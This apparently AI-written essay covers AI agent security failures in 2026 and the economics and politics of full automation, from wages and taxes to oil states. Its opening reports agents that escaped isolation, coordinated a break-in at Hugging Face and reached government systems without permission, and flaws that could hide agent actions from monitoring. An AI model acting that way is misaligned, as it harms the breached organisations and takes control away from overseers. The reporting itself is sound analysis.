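The best-documented failure so far is the break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. It happened between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test of hacking ability. OpenAI believed it had isolated about 1,200 agents from each other and from the outside world. The agents found ways to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

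OpenAI then tightened its controls, published a report and began to review what its agents had been doing elsewhere. By late October it had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI deserves credit for telling them, but the number suggests that it had failed for months to notice what its systems were doing. The summer repairs were also insufficient, since a configuration error let another model reach the internet in September.

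During the September pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to look for ways out of its restricted systems, and they found several. OpenAI fixed these and cut off internet access before it resumed training. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found further weaknesses during a pilot review, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this, and outsiders still depend largely on the company's word.

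Other cases suggest that the problem extends beyond one test or one company. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent assigned to research health spending gained access to an Australian government website and then to three more systems. According to UA.News' *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra release after tests*, OpenAI told the Australian authorities almost three months later. Britain's AI Security Institute found that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took real actions without permission in 10 of 122 test runs (about 8%), though some of the tasks were difficult or impossible to complete as set. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April.

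These failures concern alignment as well as security. Developers can often train a model to do what they want in ordinary use, but they cannot yet make it reliably respect limits when a task becomes difficult. They are better at catching the problem, at least sometimes, as when OpenAI's own tests identified the faults of GPT-6.1 Astra before customers could use it. According to Diario TI, Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, which reflects both serious effort and the extent of the problems.

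Governments are further behind. The accord lets companies choose their own auditors and sets no detailed standards for what auditors must test. In January, Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that it was deeply unclear whether society's institutions were mature enough for the power AI would give them. The year's incidents give his doubt some support. The Australian government did not hear about an intrusion into its own website for nearly three months. The incidents caused limited damage and left traces that people could investigate, but more capable systems may do harm faster than a company can trace it.

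## What would people live on once machines do all the work?

Under full automation, most people would lose the income they now live on. Workers have received about 60% of American output for over a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Without those wages, people would have to live on property, public money, or whatever their labour could still earn.

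### What sets a wage

An employer has no reason to pay a person more than a machine costs for the same work. Suppose a translator charges $40 an hour and a program does equally good work for $30. The translator has to accept $30 or lose the customer, and if the program's price falls to $3, so does the most the translator can charge. In earlier waves of automation, displaced workers moved to jobs that machines could not do. Full automation leaves only the jobs for which customers or the law insist on a person.

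The relevant price is the market price of machine time, which can stay far above the running cost while machines are scarce. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance on tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, an hour of work that costs $30 today would cost $2.31 in a year and 18 cents in two. But these tests do not cover whole jobs, and robots are not getting cheaper nearly as fast.

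Epoch AI also estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million of the most capable agents at once, or billions of agents on efficient open models. An agent can work 168 hours a week, about four times as long as a person. At human speed, 171 million agents would do the work of about 700 million people, compared with about 3.6 billion workers worldwide. If most jobs needed the most capable models, people would keep many of those jobs for a while because there would not be enough chips to run the agents.

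Even if machines are better at everything, people and machines can gain from trade, a principle economists call comparative advantage. Suppose an AI can draft 100 reports or check 200 invoices in an hour, while a person can draft one report or check ten invoices. The person is worse at both, but less so at invoices. An hour of the person's checking saves the AI three minutes, enough to draft five more reports. An employer therefore gains by hiring the person for any hourly wage below the cost of three minutes of AI time, which is $5 if the AI costs $100 an hour but 5 cents if it costs $1. The principle guarantees that some trade is worthwhile, but not that anyone can live on the proceeds. In practice, the wage would have to be even lower, because the employer would also have to pay for a desk and for correcting the person's mistakes.

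### Could wages fall below the cost of living?

Whether people could live on their wages would depend on the price of what they need. A wage of 5 cents an hour would be plenty if a day's food cost one cent. Barnett (2025), who launched Mechanize with colleagues three months later, argued in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that wages could eventually buy too little food to survive on. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can replace people in every kind of work.

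The argument starts from a standard formula for an economy's output, Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ. L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, W is land and other resources that nobody can make more of, and A is the level of technology. The exponents a, b and c add up to 1. In a competitive market the wage equals the output that one more worker adds, which is aY/L.

Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.35 and c is 0.05, and AI multiplies the number of workers by a thousand. If capital stays the same, the wage falls to 1000^(−0.4), or about 6% of its old level, because a thousand times as many workers share the same factories. If capital also grows a thousandfold, the wage falls only to 1000^(−0.05), or 71%. Improving technology by about 40% would then restore it.

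Barnett thinks that AI workers may at first multiply faster than factories and railways, which would push wages down, but that AI could also speed up invention enough to keep wages high for years. He is more pessimistic about the long run, because technology cannot improve forever. If productivity grew by just 1% a year, it would multiply by about 10¹²⁹ in 30,000 years, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, more AI workers will mean less land and energy for each worker.

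Before the Industrial Revolution, population growth kept most people poor by increasing the supply of labour. But wages could not stay below subsistence, because workers would starve and labour would become scarce again. If AI can replace workers, the lower limit on wages becomes the cost of running the AI, which may need less energy than a person. Barnett guesses there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance that they will within 100.

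The short-term figure looks high if capital can keep up. With c at 0.05, both workers and capital would have to grow a millionfold to halve the wage, even without technical progress. But the formula assumes that resources keep the same share of income no matter how scarce they become. If producers cannot easily find substitutes for land, its share will rise and wages will fall faster.

The most common objection is that AI is a form of capital, and more capital has historically raised wages. Tabarrok (2025), in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, notes that people have feared replacement by machines for hundreds of years. The economist Anton Korinek replies in a talk, *The economics of transformative AI*, that no economic law requires technology to create jobs. Technology created jobs while production could not expand without people. A power loom made its operator more productive, but an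 automatic telephone exchange replaced the operator. It matters less whether economists call AI labour or capital than whether adding a machine makes a person more useful.

The objection is more convincing when applied to the transition to full automation. Some professions require a licence, some mistakes are too serious to risk, and many patients want to talk to a human doctor. People could spend years supervising AI before it could supervise itself.

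*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how automation changes wages. In the model, all work is divided into small tasks, and machines take over the simplest first. More of one task cannot make up for a shortage of another, so people earn well as long as the tasks only they can do limit production. But workers who lose their old tasks move into those that remain. Eventually there are more people than those tasks need, so some have to do work that machines also do, and everyone's wage falls to the cost of using a machine instead.

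The table applies their formula to their starting values, on the assumption that nobody invests in more machines. The units are arbitrary.

| Tasks that machines can do | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.10 | 1.41 |
| 70% | 2.54 | 1.17 |
| 80% | 2.79 | 0.62 |
| 82% or more | 2.80 | 0.50 |

The wage falls by nearly two thirds while people are still needed for almost a fifth of all tasks. Investment can delay or prevent this fall, because more machines increase demand for the tasks only people can do. Wages therefore depend on how quickly investment grows compared with automation.

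In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages and output both grow indefinitely if machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year. If machines take over everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete, while output eventually grows by 18% a year. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In a fourth simulation, a burst of automation makes wages collapse, but some tasks remain hard to automate and wages begin to recover around the ninth year.

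In one extension of the model, a fixed resource such as minerals receives 10% of income, and wages peak after about ten years even if automation is slow. In another, AI also speeds up technical progress, and wages can eventually rise without limit. The model therefore leaves long-run wages uncertain. The depth of the wage collapse also depends on the assumption that a unit of capital does as much of any automated task as a unit of labour, which no present data can confirm. The model is most useful for showing that wages could collapse before the economy has become much richer.

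### Income without wages

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) accept that wages will probably collapse but still expect most people to become far richer. People also receive income from investments, rent and government payments, and in a much larger economy these could more than replace their wages.

Barnett and colleagues compare the end of the need to work to the end of child labour. Farm families once needed their children's work, but as machines made them richer, they sent their children to school, and most countries eventually banned child labour. Rich countries have also raised public social spending from less than 10% of output in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35% today. Barnett and colleagues expect this trend to continue until nobody has to work.

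The decline of child labor offers limited reassurance about how people would live without wages. Early British cotton mills employed many children, and Parliament had to restrict the practice. The children who stopped working also had parents who earned more than before and wanted to support them. Under full automation, parents would lose their wages too, and most of the new income would go to people outside their families.

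Barnett and colleagues call a tenfold rise in output very conservative. They write that if American tax revenue rose in proportion, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. The arithmetic works on that assumption. The federal government collected about $5.2 trillion in 2025, so a tenfold rise would bring revenue to about $52 trillion. Paying $150,000 to each of the country's roughly 267 million adults would cost $40 trillion, about three quarters of that revenue.

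But payroll taxes bring in about a third of federal revenue, and personal income tax, which falls mainly on wages, brings in about half. Suppose the economy produces 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40, and the government taxes wages at 25% and owners' income at 10%. It collects 15 + 4 = 19. If output then rises to 1,000 and all of it goes to owners, the government collects 100 at the same rates, only 5.3 times as much. If federal revenue rose by the same multiple, it would reach about $27 trillion, far less than the promised payments would cost. To raise revenue tenfold, the government would have to tax owners' income at 19%.

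Such an increase may be hard to enforce. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, point out that investors can avoid a tax by building new factories in another country. If capital earns 5% a year and investors reinvest all their profits abroad, the low-tax country will have twice as much capital as the other after about a decade. If capital earns 100% a year, that takes one year. Robot factories would not need a local workforce, so they could be built almost anywhere. But governments now limit taxes partly to encourage people to work hard, and that reason would disappear if machines did all the work. Trammell and Patel therefore think redistribution could become easier in a democracy if countries coordinated their taxes.

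Timing is another difficulty. At 18% growth a year, output takes about 14 years to increase tenfold, so someone who lost a job at the beginning would need support from an economy not much larger than today's.

Savings could help more than people might expect. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, capital earns 40% a year after depreciation once automation is complete. A family with $100,000 could then spend $40,000 a year without reducing its savings. At a return of 5%, it would need $800,000 to spend the same amount. This supports Barnett and colleagues' claim that even a small amount of capital might be enough, provided that a family owns the right kind and does not have to sell it before returns rise.

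Many families own no such capital. Trammell and Patel report that about 25% of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42% owned no stocks in 2022. Poorer households hold much of their wealth in their homes, which would produce nothing for an automated economy. Barnett and colleagues concede that people without assets might starve, but think the risk is quite small "at least for citizens of high-income democracies".

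About five in six people live outside high-income countries, and their governments could not easily tax AI companies in California or Shenzhen. Poor countries have grown faster than rich ones in recent decades by importing machinery and making better use of their cheap labour, a strategy that stops working once machines replace that labour. Trammell and Patel see some hope for countries with oil or minerals, but owners of natural resources receive only about 5% of the world's income, and foreigners own about half of South Africa's natural resources. Prosperity for nearly everyone would therefore require large transfers between countries, but the historical trend that Barnett and colleagues rely on concerns spending within countries.

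### Services that only people can provide

People might keep earning if customers still wanted something no machine could supply. In MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* (2026), Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, describes how Starbucks automated more of its coffee-making and then decided this had been a mistake. The company now employs more baristas in each store. Its chief executive said comfortable seats, ceramic cups and handwritten notes on cups had encouraged customers to stay.

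Imas argues that customers once knew their baker and weaver, but industry separated products from the people who made them. If machines make goods abundant, human connection may become the scarce thing that customers pay for. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with Imas and the economist Philip Trammell, discusses this "relational sector" as a possible source of lasting scarcity. The Starbucks example shows that some customers value human service at today's prices, although a café could offer ceramic cups and good seats without a barista. It does not show how much extra they would pay for a human if a robot could serve them for almost nothing.

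Trammell gives a mathematical version of the argument in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He measures a consumer's satisfaction as 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)), where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services only up to 1, so the consumer has no strong preference for people. But each additional unit of either adds less satisfaction than the last, and machines, unlike people, can multiply.

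Competitive prices are proportional to the satisfaction that the last unit adds, which is 10e^(−K) for goods and e^(−L) for services. If L stays at 1, people spend about 9% of their money on human services, such as concerts, when K is 1. That share rises to 52% when K reaches 5 and 99% when it reaches 10, because machine-made goods become so cheap.

Trammell thinks people probably won't end up spending nearly everything on human services. Other goods could also stay scarce, such as minerals, natural beaches and patented products. Rivals might spend without limit on weapons or lawyers, since each wants more than the other. New inventions, such as cars and smartphones, also create new wants. A Mongolian economist in the year 1000, unable to foresee them, might have predicted that people would eventually have all the horses and yurts they wanted and spend nearly everything on singers. Coca-Cola's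 original drink fell from over 50% of American soda sales in 1940 to under 20% today as other companies brought out new drinks.

Human services also take up the customer's time. Most people already watch films more often than live theatre, and if machine-made entertainment became much better, they might turn down a free ticket to a human performance. Robot taxis could likewise leave human drivers without passengers even if the drivers charged nothing.

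His comparison with soda is weaker for services that people value because of who provides them. A new drink can satisfy the same thirst as an old one, but someone who wants to play chess with a friend may not want a better opponent. People still pay to watch human chess players, although programs easily beat them. Korinek and Suh find that enough "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges, could keep wages growing even when machines can technically do everything.

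Workers could also receive a tiny share of income and still earn a decent wage. Suppose their share falls from 60% to 5% while output grows tenfold. They would then receive an amount equal to 50% of today's output (0.05 × 10), compared with 60% now, so the average wage would fall by only a sixth. Trammell accepts that wages might even rise as labour's share approaches zero. But most workers could earn far less than the average if a few famous performers earned most of the money.

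Musicians who own nothing cannot feed themselves by selling each other concerts. People who own farms or factories would have to want human services enough to support everyone who lives by selling them. American spending on arts, entertainment and recreation is now about 1.1% of output, and wages in that sector are less than 0.6% of output. Nursing and teaching employ far more people, but customers may value the result as much as the human contact.

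### Who would own the machines?

If wages provide little, the distribution of capital largely determines who is rich. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that inequality tends to grow because rich people save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will be right after full automation. Until now, capital has needed workers to use it. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as owners accumulated capital, its returns fell and wages rose. Robots can use the extra hammers, which removes this check on inequality.

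Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, about 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in public companies. Trammell and Patel think that full automation could bring it to around 0.95 for incomes. The highest recorded figure for any country is South Africa's 0.63 in 2014. The coefficient might rise even further, since the wealth of those who saved most would keep growing relative to everyone else's. Large investors can also buy into private companies, whose share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

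Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, points out that the argument combines several separate questions, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax. The conclusion about inequality does not depend on all of them, but it does depend on legal ownership surviving an enormous change. Scott Alexander questions whether it would in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (Astral Codex Ten), suggesting that AI might kill everyone or disrupt society so completely that property loses its meaning.

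Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, disputes the view that humans will keep control because they will own the machines, much as a landed aristocracy once controlled societies in which others did the work. Owning land did not protect the aristocrats from being overtaken by industrialists, who began with much less but soon became richer because factories earned higher returns than land and could expand more easily. AI may create new kinds of capital, such as computing power or artificial minds, that overtake today's fortunes in the same way.

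Suppose a landowner is 100 times as rich as a factory owner. If the land grows in value by 2% a year and the factories by 15%, the factory owner catches up in about 38 years. The landowner can avoid this by selling some land and buying shares in factories, as some British aristocrats did with railways. Beren's argument is therefore strongest if today's owners cannot buy the new capital, perhaps because it belongs to private companies or to AI systems that own themselves. Most people would be at greater risk than the aristocrats, because they have less to invest and may need to spend what they have.

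*The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* uses the same comparison with the aristocracy but describes a peaceful future in which people and AI systems share power. Others want people to remain active owners. TIME's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* argues that people could have real economic power if they control an AI and the data it uses, but that those who wait for a basic income might never receive it.

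People who own capital could live well and still lose their influence, an outcome that Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. A family that earns 40% a year on $100,000 and spends all the earnings can spend $40,000 a year indefinitely, but its capital never grows. If the economy's total capital grows by 18% a year, the family's share of it falls to about one twenty-seventh of the original share in 20 years. The family can still buy what it wants, but its purchases have much less effect on what the economy produces.

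If AI systems came to control more spending, they might direct most of the economy towards building computers and running calculations that mean nothing to people. Output and living standards could keep rising, so people might not notice the change until they had little power to reverse it.

### How a richer economy could leave people hungry

Absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer meet their basic needs, could happen even if their incomes rose. Suppose a household's income rises from $20,000 to $100,000 a year, while the price of the food, land and energy it needs rises from $8,000 to $160,000. At first the household spends 40% of its income on these necessities. Later its entire income buys only five eighths of them. This could happen even if total output had grown a hundredfold and films and software had become free, because films and software can't replace food, land or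 energy.

People have starved before because they could no longer buy food. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen argued that Bengal had only slightly less food in 1943 than in previous years. Wartime spending had raised the price of rice much faster than rural labourers' wages, and between two and three million people died. Some historians think the harvest was much worse than Sen believed, but the people who starved were mainly those whose wages could no longer buy rice.

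AI would have the same effect only if other buyers could pay far more than the household for the same land and energy. A farmer, for example, might earn more by leasing a field for solar panels or a robot factory than by growing wheat on it. The supply of land and energy would also have to grow more slowly than demand, and governments would have to let the highest bidder take them.

A falling human share of spending would not by itself make firms stop supplying people, though Kulveit and colleagues fear it might. If people accounted for only 1% of spending in an economy that had grown a thousandfold, they would still spend ten times as much as the whole economy produces today. Firms would have good reason to serve a market that large unless they could earn more by using the same resources elsewhere.

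Cheaper production could keep necessities affordable. Suppose $2,000 of the original $8,000 pays for scarce land and other natural resources, and $6,000 pays for work and equipment. If robots cut the cost of work and equipment by 90%, to $600, the total would reach $160,000 only if the resources cost $159,400, about 80 times as much as before. If the resources became only ten times as expensive, the household would pay $20,600 and have almost $80,000 left.

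AI could also reduce the land and energy each person needs, by increasing crop yields for example, or it could produce more energy in deserts and at sea. Trammell and Patel note that the price of a typical American house buys more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so land is far from scarce today. They expect natural resources to receive a small share of income for a long time, but they expect that share to approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world.

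Very fast growth could make machines compete with crops for sunlight sooner. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, while the Earth's surface absorbs roughly 90,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use grew by 18% a year, as output does in Korinek and Suh's simulation, it would reach that amount in about 50 years. More efficient machines or power stations in space could postpone the competition, but people born today could still live to see it.

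## Would states go on serving people whose work they do not need?

If machines did all the work, most people would live on dividends or public payments, and both depend on the state. Shareholders can collect dividends only while courts and police uphold their claims, and public payments last only while a government chooses to make them. Governments now have practical reasons to look after people, because people staff government offices, pay taxes and fight wars. Full automation would remove most of these reasons.

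### The record of redistribution

Barnett and colleagues expect governments to keep supporting people because governments have spent more on support as they have grown richer. Much of the past century's rise in social spending has gone to people who find it hard to work, such as the elderly, disabled people and parents of young children. The rich had an obvious reason to stop this, but most rich countries still tax high incomes at higher rates, and welfare programmes are typically the largest item in their budgets. Barnett and colleagues conclude that the rich have limited political power, and add that campaign spending has only small effects on how people vote.

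The trend is real, but over the same century governments also came to need healthy, educated workers and large armies, so we cannot tell from it whether wealth or need caused the rise. Pensions support people who no longer work, but they are also a promise to people who are still working and paying contributions. People with severe disabilities from birth are a better test, because many will never hold a job. Rich democracies support them, though often not generously, so governments evidently do help some people who will never be useful to them. But this group is small, and the working majority pays for its support knowing that anyone can have a disabled child.

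Democracies have not always treated people who live on public money as full citizens. Until 1918, British men who accepted poor relief generally lost their vote.

### Do the rich get their way?

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page examined 1,779 policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about. For each change, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among people at the 90th income percentile, recorded the positions of interest groups, and checked whether the government adopted the change within four years.

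On its own, middle-income opinion significantly predicted policy. But once Gilens and Page controlled for the views of the affluent and of interest groups, its estimated effect fell almost to zero. A proposed policy change had about a 30% chance of adoption whether few or most middle-income people wanted it. The chance was 18% when one in five affluent people supported the change and 45% when four in five did.

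Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, reached a milder conclusion from the same data. Majorities of the rich and the middle-income group agreed on 1,594 of the changes, or 89.6%. On the other 185, the rich got their way 98 times and the middle 87 times. The rich therefore won 53% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split.

Both results can be right. The two groups agree so often that their influence is hard to separate statistically. Gilens and Page also considered how widespread support was within each group, while Branham and colleagues looked mainly at which side the majority was on. Even when both majorities agreed, a change was about 10 percentage points more likely to pass if it had more support among the rich than among the middle.

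The pattern is similar in Europe. Persson and Sundell (2023), in *The Rich Have a Slight Edge*, studied about 3,000 proposals in thirty countries. On average, 57.1% of the richest fifth got the outcome they wanted on a proposal, compared with 53.7% of the poorest fifth. The gap was no smaller in countries with strong unions, high turnout, low inequality or stricter rules on campaign donations.

Barnett and colleagues are therefore right that the rich do not simply control democratic governments, although the rich do have an advantage. But the "rich" in these studies are the top tenth or fifth by income, and most of them live on salaries, which may be one reason they so often agree with people on middle incomes. Under full automation, the main conflict could be between people who own a great deal and people who live on public payments, who would disagree directly about taxes. Gilens and Page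 found that policy changes opposed by both the affluent and interest groups were especially unlikely to pass, and that most of these changes were tax increases.

### Taxpayers and soldiers

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) that European rulers shared power with ordinary people because they needed their help to wage war. Rulers could not pay for their wars from their own lands, so they needed taxes. After France began mass conscription in 1793, they increasingly needed large numbers of their own young men as soldiers too. People resisted, and rulers often won their cooperation by granting parliaments, legal rights and eventually pensions and votes. The British law that ended the poor-relief rule in 1918 also gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, and to men aged 19 or over who had served in the war.

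States did not always serve the people they needed. Russia conscripted serfs for 25-year terms and gave them no vote, because landlords could hand them over by force. Ordinary people gained most where rulers needed them and they could refuse.

Kulveit and colleagues, who draw on Tilly, argue that AI could end states' dependence on their citizens. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to educate them. If AI also did its policing, the government might be able to predict protests and prevent them. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to write and interpret laws too complicated for voters to follow. Meanwhile, crime might fall and public services improve, so people might not object to the change until they had lost the means to reverse it.

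In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) extend the argument to companies. They think powerful organisations look after people because those people bring in money or can threaten the organisation's hold on power. Technology firms offered engineers free meals because rivals wanted the same engineers, and governments build schools partly because educated people pay more tax. Drago and Laine argue that governments would no longer have an economic reason to fund schools, even if parents always wanted human teachers.

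In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine also say they would start to worry when rich countries came to depend on AI companies for revenue about as much as Norway and Saudi Arabia depend on oil. Norway gets about 30% of its government revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia about 75%. In 2022, taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies.

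The argument that states would stop serving people whose work they do not need is weakest for democracies, where people who produce nothing can still vote a government out. A politician who wants pensioners' votes has a reason to protect pensions even though pensioners do not work. People's continued economic support would therefore depend largely on whether they kept an effective vote.

### Citizens as a burden

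David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that states would go on serving people whose work they did not need. In an August 2025 interview with Wilbin, he argued that liberal democracy spread because countries with educated, free citizens had stronger economies and armies. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. Once AI did the work, he argued, citizens would cost money and contribute nothing, and they could improve their position only by demanding more from the government.

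Duvenaud expects this to make freedom harder for governments to tolerate. Most people now have jobs to go to and cannot block roads all day. If 30 or 40% of people had nothing else to do, he thinks protests could bring down a state that allowed them. Governments that restricted civil liberties would then have an advantage over those that did not, whichever party was in power.

Duvenaud also expects people to become less tolerant of each other. Today a neighbour who starts a successful business usually takes nothing from anyone else. If everyone lived on a fixed public budget, any extra money for one group would come from another, and each group would have reason to want its rivals less educated and less able to make their case. He concedes that people could also campaign together for a larger budget.

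Supporting people would probably not put a state at a decisive disadvantage for long. Paying every American adult $20,000 a year would cost about $5.3 trillion, or 18% of an annual output of $30 trillion. If output grew tenfold, the same payments would take 1.8% of it, and after a hundredfold rise, less than 0.2%. A rival state that paid nothing would then gain very little, unless land and energy had become so expensive that people needed far more money. The burden would be heaviest early in the transition, when people still had most of their power to insist on support.

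Property rights face a similar problem. Duvenaud compares human owners of a machine economy to kings, who once owned everything and became figureheads. He does not claim to prove that people would lose even a small share of the wealth, and his own example suggests that they might keep that much. In 1760 George III gave up the income from most of the Crown's lands in return for a fixed yearly payment from Parliament. His successors lost nearly all their political power but stayed very rich. The Russian royal family, by contrast, lost its property in the revolution and was murdered in 1918. Legal title alone protected neither family, because both outcomes depended on what the people in power wanted.

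### Is the automation of force what matters?

Some people think the debate pays too much attention to work. Medieval lords depended on peasants for their food and still treated them badly. On this view, ordinary people gained rights when firearms made mass armies effective, because rulers then needed them to fight. They would lose those rights once AI weapons made mass armies useless, even if they kept their jobs.

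Jan Kulveit replies that force is not a unique source of power, because one kind of power can partly be exchanged for another. For example, a government that lives on oil money rather than taxes can hire mercenaries to control its people. Modern armies are also small compared with the populations they protect, and many could already suppress a large revolt if they were willing. He thinks economic power and culture help restrain them. A defender of the military explanation can answer that governments at war still want more people, as Russia's efforts to raise its birth rate suggest.

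History does not fit the military explanation closely. Russia had a mass army long before its soldiers could vote, while New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without needing them to fight. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States in 1973. Neither then took votes away from ordinary people, and both now spend a larger share of output on social programmes than they did at the time. But both still needed workers, taxpayers and a smaller number of soldiers.

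That last point matters because soldiers can refuse orders. In Petrograd in 1917, troops sent to put down demonstrations joined them instead, and the tsar fell within days. Refusal does not always work. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, but the government removed and imprisoned him, and his army joined the crackdown under other commanders. Still, no ruler has been able to ignore the risk of refusal altogether. Kulveit and colleagues note that a government cannot do too much harm to the part of the population its soldiers come from.

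If machines did the work but people still made up the army and police, a government would gain less from looking after its citizens, but it would still risk revolt if it neglected them. If machines also replaced the soldiers and police, the government could neglect its citizens without that risk.

### What happened in oil states

Rentier states, which are funded by a resource such as oil rather than by taxes on their people's work, are the nearest existing test. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those with more oil tended to be less democratic, even after accounting for income and religion. He argued that oil money let governments keep taxes low, buy political support and build up their security forces.

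Comparisons between countries can mislead, however, because oil states may differ from others in ways unrelated to oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2007) therefore compared each country with itself over time, to see whether it became less democratic as it grew more dependent on its resources. This removes the effect of a country's fixed traits, such as its geography or colonial past. They found no sign that resources undermined democracy or kept dictators in power. Their 2011 version used data going back to 1800.

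Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran Haber and Menaldo's models on the same data but allowed oil's effect to change around 1980. Before 1918 no country produced even $100 worth of oil per person a year, so most of the two centuries of data contain almost no relevant evidence. Foreign companies also kept most of the profits from poorer countries' oil until the 1970s, when governments took over the industry or forced the companies to accept less.

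From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without much oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without much oil democratized more than twice as often. When Andersen and Ross counted as oil-rich only countries that produced at least $500 worth of oil per person, the difference was fivefold. Haber and Menaldo had also pointed out that most resource-rich countries became more democratic over time. Andersen and Ross reply that these countries should be compared with countries without oil, which made much more progress over the same period.

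Andersen and Ross make the stronger case, because their account explains why the two sides found different results. But regional differences may explain part of the pattern they attribute to oil. Many of the countries that became democracies after 1980 were in Latin America and Eastern Europe, where the end of Soviet control had a large effect, while many oil states are in the Middle East. Andersen and Ross's finding also concerns whether dictatorships become democracies, so it does not show that established democracies fail when they find oil.

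Oil seems to have held back democracy only once governments began to collect the revenue from it. Taxing AI companies heavily could therefore make governments less dependent on their citizens, even though citizens would need the revenue. Letting the companies keep their profits would avoid that problem, but people would have no income from the state and the companies might become more powerful than the state.

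### Why some oil states share the money

Norway is the optimists' strongest example. Its national fund, which invests the country's oil income, is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each inhabitant. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, warns that other countries may find it hard to copy Norway. When it discovered oil, Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials, working courts and an active press. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not.

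This evidence is encouraging for people in established democracies. But Norway still gets about 70% of its revenue from other sources and needs people to do almost all its work, so its government has never been fully tempted to stop serving them.

Oman and Equatorial Guinea show how differently autocrats can use similar resource incomes. Between 1995 and 2014, each country earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor while the president's circle kept the money.

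The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute the difference to the threats rulers face. Sultan Qaboos took over Oman in 1970 during a communist-backed rebellion in the south, and he responded by sending soldiers and building roads, schools and clinics. He needed the rebels to stop fighting, even though he did not need their labour. Drago and Laine accept this explanation but doubt that rulers' fear of revolt would help people under AI. A ruler who shares money out of fear can stop when the fear passes, and AI surveillance and armed drones could make a successful uprising almost impossible.

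### Humanity as the citizens of Qatar

Barnett and colleagues use another oil and gas state, Qatar, to show how well people might live. Migrants make up about 94% of its workforce, yet citizens receive most of the welfare benefits and can retire at 50 with a minimum pension of more than $5,700 a month. In the comparison, humanity corresponds to the citizens, and trillions of AI workers and robots correspond to the migrants.

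The comparison overstates how much of Qatar's wealth comes from migrants' work. Qatar has some of the largest gas reserves in the world, and gas exports pay for both the pensions and much of the building that migrants do. A country could not become as rich as Qatar just by admitting as many migrants. The larger point still holds, since AI would produce the wealth itself, but Qatar is mainly an example of a government sharing resource income with a small group.

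Qatar's citizens keep their position because the law rarely lets migrants become citizens and a migrant's right to stay usually depends on a job. The government can deport workers who organise strikes. Citizens hold the senior posts in the ministries, police and army, and the large American air base at Al Udeid helps deter foreign attack. The ruling family also has reason to keep citizens content, because they are best placed to remove it.

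Very little of this would protect humans from AI systems that wanted more. Migrants in Qatar do not command the police or run the ministries, but under full automation AI would do both. Nobody could remove the AI workers, because the economy and the state would stop without them. Rulers who left their fighting to others have sometimes been overthrown by their own soldiers. The sultans of Egypt relied on an army of enslaved soldiers called Mamluks, who killed the sultan in 1250 and ruled until 1517. Humans could safely live like Qatari citizens only if AI systems continued to obey them or to want them to prosper.

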